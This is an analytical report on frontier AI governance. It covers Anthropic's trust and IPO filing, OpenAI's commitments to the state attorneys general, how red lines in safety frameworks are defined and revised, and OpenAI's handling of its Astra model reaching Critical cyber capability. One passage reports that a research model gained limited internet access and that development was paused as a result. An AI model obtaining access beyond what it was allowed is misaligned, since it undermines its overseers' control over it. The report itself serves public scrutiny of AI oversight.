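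These questions were open until shortly before Anthropic went public. On 7 October 2026, loops (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that outsiders still could not check whether the trust agreement contained extra rules on choosing trustees, or whether a separate voting agreement obliged the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Neither agreement was public, and loops asked Anthropic to publish both.

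The same post shows why formal powers need checking against who is in office. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left the trust without a majority, since it had chosen three of the sitting directors and shareholders had chosen the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

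### What the October 2026 filing revealed

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) catalogues the filing's 33 exhibits, which include the charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. Anthropic disclosed the trust agreement as it prepared to sell shares, after three years of requests had failed to produce it.

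Describing the trust in a securities filing also exposes Anthropic to much more legal risk than describing it in a blog post did. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, and the company usually can't defend itself by showing that the mistake was honest.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. It also describes a new power for the seven co-founders, who jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. A reader who studied the structure carefully in 2023 would now have an outdated picture of who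 controls the company.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no expiry date. Reuters reports that after the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes taking over the board slower.

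The power to override the trust also seems to have shifted from investors toward the founders. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees other than the founders get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors are less of a threat to the trust than critics feared, and insiders are a greater one. That is probably an improvement if the main danger is pressure for profit, but it helps less if the danger is that the founders themselves misjudge a risk.

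The company also has a check on the trust's appointments. When the trust names the "designated" director, one of its four, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Reuters reported that Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. A co-founder therefore has a say in whether the designated director's appointment or removal goes to an employee vote.

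Some press accounts had made the trust sound stronger than this. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said it could stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the trust acts through its directors, but replacing a director to stop a release would be slow, and a release can happen within days.

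It is less clear who can stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, read the filing as showing who has that authority and urged investors to test whether the authority would survive a missed revenue target. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Investors would also struggle to apply Sharma's test because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, as Rijo found.

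Now that Anthropic is listed, it must generally report any amendment to its charter or bylaws within four business days, describing the new provision and any provision it replaces. If shareholders had to vote on the change, they will already have seen it in the papers for the meeting. The duty to report an amendment to the trust agreement, the document critics most wanted to see, depends more on whether the change is important to investors.

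### OpenAI's commitments to two states

OpenAI's constraints come from a negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed both not to oppose its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025, after both had obtained concessions, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's, Rob Bonta, said he would not oppose the plan in court, as Fortune (2025) reported.

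The California Attorney General (2025) has published a signed memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which includes terms that OpenAI had to write into the new company's charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N stock, and the charter limits changes that would harm its rights. Under the memorandum, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

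Another term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation generally have to balance its mission against those interests. A director who delays a product for safety reasons could cite the rule if investors sued. The rule is less useful for forcing a delay, because the directors themselves have to recognise that a decision raises a safety issue. If they treat a launch date as a commercial matter, they can weigh stockholders' interests against the mission.

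Delaware's conditions are also public, but they appear in an official announcement, Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The conditions required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives the directors' information on safety and security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

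OpenAI appears to have met the condition on directors. Stokel-Walker reports that Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board, and that Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and is only a non-voting observer at the company. This commitment is unusually easy to check because it has a date, a number and names that anyone can look up.

Outsiders can't check the power to halt a release in the same way. If the committee never uses it, every release may have been safe enough, the committee may have settled its objections privately, or it may have been reluctant to confront the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement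 protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she worried that many directors serve on both boards. She added that it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed when it has to disclose so little.

The attorneys general can enforce all this, and the Foundation can use its rights as a shareholder, but a customer or campaign group can only ask the states to act. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the deal and to evaluate, among other things, whether OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition had the memorandum's text but very little information about how OpenAI was carrying it out.

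The states and OpenAI could also change the terms. A critic quoted by Fortune in June 2026 said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. A public official would have to approve any amendment, so it would be harder to obtain than a new version of a safety framework. But an attorney general can come under political pressure, and a successor may have different priorities.

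### Disclosing waivers

Charters and trust agreements mostly set out who has power. A safety framework is closer to a code of conduct, and US securities law already has a rule about changing or suspending such a code. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its board set aside the company's code so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. After the collapse, Congress responded with the rule in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

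Under the resulting rules, a public company must state whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior finance and accounting officers and, if not, explain why. It must make the code available. If it amends the code, it must disclose what changed within four business days, in a public filing or on its website. The same deadline applies if it grants one of those officers a waiver, and the notice must give the nature of the waiver, the officer's name and the date.

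A waiver means that the company approves a material departure from the code. The rules also cover an "implicit waiver", where the company fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure. Without this provision, a company could avoid disclosure by never formally approving a departure.

The duty is narrow, since the code has to cover only honesty, conflicts of interest, accurate reporting and obeying the law, and need not mention product safety. Companies don't have to report technical or administrative amendments to the code. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange also require companies to disclose waivers for directors and other executive officers, but not for other staff.

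Some evidence suggests that the rule doesn't work well. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller found that companies seldom reported waivers. They tended to disclose deals with their own executives later, in annual filings, under a different rule. A company can avoid needing waivers for such deals by writing a code that permits them with the right approval. The study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how they behave, because the prospect of a public notice may have deterred some executives from seeking waivers, and that effect would be hard to observe.

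A similar duty would still fill a gap in the rules on safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to publish material changes to its framework, but has no equivalent requirement for a company that departs from the framework without changing it. A waiver notice could name the provision, the model, the person who approved the departure and the date the exception ends. Readers would then know that the rule was suspended in one case, which they can't learn from comparing versions because the text would be the same.

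In August 2026, for example, OpenAI would have had to decide whether slowing work on Astra departed from its duty to halt development. Implicit waivers could matter even more. If the testing that Bonta is suing over broke a provision of the framework, and senior staff knew and did nothing, the company would have had to disclose it even though no one had signed an exception.

The effect of a duty to disclose waivers would depend heavily on how firmly companies write their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's safety roadmaps as public goals, "not hard commitments", so missing one would not obviously require a waiver. A disclosure duty could also encourage companies to turn firm rules into goals, much as the ethics rule rewards a permissive code.

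Companies would also have a legal reason not to disclose waivers. If the waived provision is part of the framework that SB 53 enforces, a waiver notice comes close to admitting a violation. Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for a departure that a company discloses promptly, but they probably shouldn't remove it, because a company could then escape any rule by announcing that it was ignoring it.

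In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI read a clause as not applying to its model. A company that does this would see nothing to disclose, so the disclosure duty would have to cover any contestable reading that a company relies on to skip a safeguard. Lawmakers could also require companies to regularly sign a statement that they have granted no waivers, explicit or implicit. Companies could then no longer safely stay silent, and a false statement could itself break SB 53's ban on misleading the public.

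## What counts as an explicit red line

A company can only waive a rule that is firm enough to break, and many sentences in safety frameworks are not that firm. Almost any conduct is compatible with a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. For a limit to count as an explicit red line, a reader should be able to find five things in the published text:

- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings the rule into effect
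- who judges whether a model has met the trigger
- what the company must then do, or stop doing
- any exceptions
- who may waive the rule, for one model or by rewriting it for all of them

A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective. A precise trigger achieves little if the people who want to release a model also judge whether it has met the trigger, or can rewrite the rule the week before release. An explicit red line isn't necessarily strict, since a company could publish a clear limit that no model is likely to reach.

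### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, traces what happened to that promise. The original text had only a narrow exception related to competitors, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

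Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment but changed the trigger and widened the exception. The first version had prescribed details of the testing, such as a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic replaced these with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. That is a fair point about testing, but the change made the line harder to check. An outsider with the test results can check whether a company left a sixfold buffer, but people can keep disagreeing about whether an affirmative case is good enough.

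Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the 2026 rewrite, required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Because of this default, Anthropic turned on its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 without having established that any model was dangerous enough to need them. These protections are measures against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers.

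If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

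The policy therefore contained a pause, with a trigger and a required action. But the same two executives decided whether the trigger had been met and approved the interim measures, and a footnote let either of them settle unintended ambiguities in the wording. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, but did not need either body's consent.

A wider exception, in another footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The red line was also incomplete, because Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 protections it expected to need for the next thresholds. Nobody could say in advance what it would take to avoid a pause at those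 thresholds.

Version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it turned the stricter ones for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. Williams and Freund also think it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the more modest commitments it still makes on its own.

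In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of unclear evidence, unhelpful politics and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them. On the requirements, Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

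Under the old rule, if Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the line, it had to act as though the model had. Anthropic did this in 2025 and described the burden as reasonable, so ambiguity alone did not make the rule unworkable. The bigger problem was that the next level up could have required Anthropic to stop for a long time while competitors carried on. Anthropic considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 protections so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have kept the appearance of a red line while requiring very little, so openly dropping the promise was more honest.

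### Lines that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still contains some rules that can delay a model. They are in an appendix and depend on what other companies do. The two that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

One rule applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic must then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The other rule applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level, or about to reach it, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match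 or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. A weaker rule applies when a rival has adopted a single protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The required actions are substantial, but the conditions that trigger them will be hard to meet. Companies keep much of what they know about unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The appendix also doesn't require a delay in a very plausible situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the rules don't cover, but this only describes an attitude, so Anthropic can't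 violate it.

The new policy does improve on the old one's approval requirements. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report containing this argument. Under the old footnote, lowering the requirements was a policy change, on which the board had to consult the trust but did not need its approval.

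OpenAI has its own exception, which lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

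OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's old one, which also covered a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold. The duty to announce matters most, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the exception. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is a much weaker condition, since the rival might have almost none. The condition about overall risk would prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards to just above that level, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met this condition.

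The table applies the five parts to three of these rules.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 rule, version 2.2 | Anthropic's rule for when it leads, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Critical cyber rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below a threshold, and the ASL-3 protections are not ready | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A model can attack well-defended systems in specified ways without a person guiding it |
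| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" where information is lacking | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Required action | Interim protections or, failing those, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training comparable models | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained | Halt development until OpenAI has specified protections that meet a Critical standard |
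| Exceptions | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | The rule lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | A rival has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards |
| Who may waive it | The board, by changing the policy after consulting the trust | The board, in the same way | The leadership can reject recommendations, with oversight by a board committee |

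In all three, company insiders decide whether the trigger that would force the company to stop has been met, though OpenAI may seek independent opinions and Anthropic consults its trust.

### Edits to a single part

A company can weaken a red line by changing a few words in one of the five parts. Meta's framework originally said "Do not release" for models rated as high risk, and Meta later changed this to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the original also allowed a release once Meta had reduced the risk to a moderate level. But the default is now to release with mitigations, whereas a team previously needed a reason why the ban no longer applied.

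Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research concerns models that substantially accelerate AI progress. DeepMind used to give "2x" as an example but has removed that figure. Without it, the pace of progress could double and the company could still say that the acceleration was not substantial. However, the pace of AI progress is hard to measure, and the figure may have implied more precision than DeepMind could deliver.

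xAI's framework had one of the few purely numerical limits in the industry. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. xAI has since replaced the number with a qualitative test. The old limit was very lax, as a model could lie 49% of the time and pass. It was still more useful than the new one for catching a violation, since anyone who could run the benchmark could check it. A good qualitative test might well demand more honesty than that, but outsiders would struggle to show that a particular model had failed it.

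When a company removes a whole category of risk from its framework, it also removes every red line in that category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. It said it would instead handle the issue through its usage rules and its document on model behaviour.

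### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

Companies have rarely had to apply their most serious limits, so OpenAI's experience with Astra in August 2026 is the best available evidence of what happens when a model reaches one. In April 2025, when OpenAI published the current wording of its duty to halt development, it had not yet written the Critical standard of protection that would end a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

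On 6 August, OpenAI reached its first conclusion, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused activities that fell short of its new security requirements. It also introduced monitoring that could interrupt risky activity and that covered every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

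Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other activities involving Astra. Some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements and went ahead. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

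On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run after a two-week pause. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had played no part. The pause, the most drastic step of the summer, was therefore a response to an accident and not to the capability threshold.

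It is doubtful that OpenAI "halted" Astra, since some of the work never stopped. But on OpenAI's timetable, the duty to halt may never have applied. The duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only on the day it declared its protections good enough. Astra was therefore never officially Critical without protections OpenAI considered good enough. This need not mean OpenAI acted in bad faith, since testing takes time and OpenAI took burdensome precautions while it tested. But when a rule takes effect only after a formal finding, whoever makes the finding controls when the rule takes effect. Under a default like Anthropic's old one, where failing to rule out a capability counts as reaching it, the halt would have started on 7 August.

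OpenAI applied its April 2025 definition of the threshold without rewording it, because the evidence matched the definition almost exactly. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built a complete attack that took control of the underlying computer when someone opened a file. On a set of 20 recent, serious browser vulnerabilities, it also discovered and used two that nobody had known about.

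It is less clear what has replaced the rest of the text. Both Axios and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the August announcement as a rewrite. OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment, and it gave no date or draft.

The closest thing to a replacement so far appears to be OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It describes safeguards by stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them inside the company and protecting against misuse after release. A model must now pass a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also disclosed another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An incident again caused the pause, and no capability threshold was involved.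 If OpenAI's next model reaches Critical in self-improvement, the 2025 wording will apparently still be readers' only guide to what must happen.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a more ambitious proposal, to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI offered this as a starting point for shared standards, so it is not yet a limit the company has set for itself.

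### Whether hard thresholds distort judgment

Supporters of hard lines argue that a company can only be caught breaking a rule if the rule is precise. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), preferred them to general calls for a pause because they were concrete. Under an RSP, a company could scale up its models only if the results of specified evaluations allowed it. An explicit line also helps a safety team that wants to delay a launch, because the team can point to a sentence that the board has approved.

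Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, has made the most detailed case against them. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the expected protections in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, with little benefit to the public that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

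His other main argument is that a company may spend a long time in what he calls the "grey zone", where it cannot show that its models are safe but also cannot convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If it pauses then, he expects outsiders to see the pause as a false alarm. He also worries that people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and that the resulting irritation will turn colleagues against safety work in general.

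Karnofsky still sees value in public targets. He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help) on chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he thinks they would not have done so without something very like the policy. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's new safety roadmaps are supposed to contain such goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the consequences of missing them, rather than a halt to training.

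Many of the replies were about trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but argued that the policy had always included escape clauses and been open to revision. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. He said the abandoned commitments included a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

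In another exchange in the same discussion, one participant insisted that the old policy had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause. A second replied that the text left out the crucial condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders still had to think a pause was a good idea, since they could otherwise change the policy. In terms of the five parts, the first speaker was right about the trigger and the second about the power to waive. Both companies have been open about that power, as Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* each describe the framework as a "living document".

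Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If it had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. But they think something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

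Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible, particularly since he was describing his own employer, but it doesn't show that hard thresholds are the cause. The pressure arose because crossing a threshold had a severe consequence and the company that would suffer it also judged whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic responded by making the consequence less severe. It could also have changed the judge, for example by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about external review, but version 3.4 requires it mainly when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so a little of the old incentive remains. The trust can now also request a review, which helps.

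In the Astra case, OpenAI declared its own model Critical despite the cost and the publicity, so companies don't always give in to the pressure. But less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and its announcement that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A delay that short is much easier to bear than a pause of several years, and the case fits Karnofsky's view that companies respond better to requirements they can meet.

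### The threshold for automated AI research

If anyone can draw a precise line in advance, Anthropic should have drawn one for automated AI research, because it has worked on this threshold since 2024 and treats it as one of the most important in its policy.

Version 2.2 had two thresholds. A model met the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It met the higher one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year. To quantify that progress, Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied, these give about 35 times a year. Two years of such progress is 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

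The result is less exact than it looks because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true figure had been 2, annual progress would have been about 23.5 times, and the threshold would have been around 550. That error would have been hard to detect, but it would have changed the threshold by roughly half.

Version 3.0 merged the two thresholds into one, based on the higher. In April 2026, version 3.1 changed how Anthropic would apply it. Anthropic called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged some substantive changes. Version 3.4 changed it again in July. Anthropic had used three wordings in five months, without saying that any model had crossed the threshold.

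Under the July wording, a model meets the threshold in either of two cases. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

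Anthropic's July revision clarified that AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing, a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, perhaps because chips had become scarce, and AI restored the old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace would not have changed. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect that.

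This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it narrows the trigger. The same definition determines when Anthropic's two rules on delay can apply and when external review can become compulsory, so narrowing it postpones all three. An outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the definition because it noticed a gap, because its models were getting close to the threshold, or both. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

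The threshold is difficult to apply largely because Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. Its biological threshold has a milder version of the same problem because it depends on how much a model helps people, which takes slow trials with human participants to measure. OpenAI's cyber threshold held up when applied to a real model because it describes things that a model either does or doesn't do in a test. So it seems possible to draw some precise lines in advance, mainly for tasks that a tester can watch a model perform.

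Anthropic could apply this lesson to research as well. The current replacement test is fairly concrete, but it would be met very late, when a model could already do the job of every researcher in the company. The abandoned test about an entry-level researcher would have given an earlier warning and required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. In the current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding.

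### Red lines in military contracts

AI companies also set red lines for their customers. A customer has to agree to these limits in a contract before they apply. They are then binding in a way that most of a safety framework is not, because the company can sue or withdraw its service if the customer breaks them.

Anthropic had been working with the Pentagon since July 2025 under an agreement worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give them up. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth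 moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

This was two days after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, a limit on its own conduct that it considered too burdensome. Yet it accepted serious consequences to keep two limits on the conduct of a customer, the Pentagon. One difference is that the limits on the Pentagon did not require Anthropic to stop building models. They were also easy to state in a sentence, so everyone involved could tell what giving them up would mean.

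OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said it had similar red lines and published several passages of the contract to support this. The passages allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI negotiated an addition that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

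The weapons clause is much weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons. It applies only where other rules require human control, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI said the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen it. The company also pointed to controls such as running the models only in the cloud and keeping its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. These could matter more than the wording because they would give OpenAI some chance of noticing a violation.

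The word "intentional" also leaves a gap in the surveillance clause. An agency could collect Americans' data incidentally while pursuing a foreign target and then use a model to analyse it. The two sides might disagree about whether that was intentional surveillance.

The public cannot settle these questions from what the companies released. Anthropic described its two exceptions in public statements but did not publish its contract. OpenAI published only the passages of its agreement that it considered most relevant. A definition elsewhere in the agreement, or a clause on which terms prevail in a conflict, could change what those passages require.

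## Versions, changelogs and marked-up comparisons

A company can change its limits after publishing them. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Readers therefore need the text that was in force on a given day and a way to compare it with later versions.

### The parts of a version history

A usable version history has five parts: every past text at an address that keeps working, a label and effective date for each text, a marked-up comparison with the text before it, a list of the material changes and their direction, and the reasons for them. An invented clause shows why one part can't stand in for another. Suppose version 1 of a company's framework reads:

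> Before every release, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the model scores above 60%, we will not release it.

In version 2, the company replaces this with:

> Before every major release, we will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the model scores above 50%, we will not release it until we have added safeguards.

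The company has made four changes. It now acts at a lower score, which is stricter. But it also tests fewer releases, does the testing itself and can release a high-scoring model once it has added safeguards, all of which are looser.

| Part of the history | What a reader learns | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | Version 1 required an outside laboratory | When version 1 stopped applying, and where else in a long document the wording differs |
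| Label and effective date | Version 2 took effect on 1 September, so a model released in August came under version 1 | What changed |
| Marked-up comparison | All four edits, along with every corrected comma | Which edits matter, and whether the promise of outside testing has moved to another document |
| List of material changes with direction | "Outside testing removed: weaker", and three similar entries | Why the company made the changes, and any change it did not think worth listing |
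| Reasons | The laboratory needed two months for each test | Anything about changes the company chose not to explain |

On their own, the reasons for a change are the least informative part. The invented company could truthfully write that it had lowered its biological threshold and made testing faster, and many readers would conclude that the clause had become stricter. A marked-up comparison is much harder to slant because software produces it from the two texts. The list of changes is more useful to a reader with only ten minutes, but it depends on the company's judgment of which changes are material. If the company publishes both, readers can search the comparison for changes missing from the list.

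Readers still have to interpret the changes that a comparison marks. Zhu (2026) examined the comparison Anthropic published for version 3.1 of its policy in *Silent Revision*, a study of how much companies' accounts of their revisions leave out. The comparison marks 15 passages, of which six had editorial edits and the other nine made up five material changes. For two of those five, the comparison did not show whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

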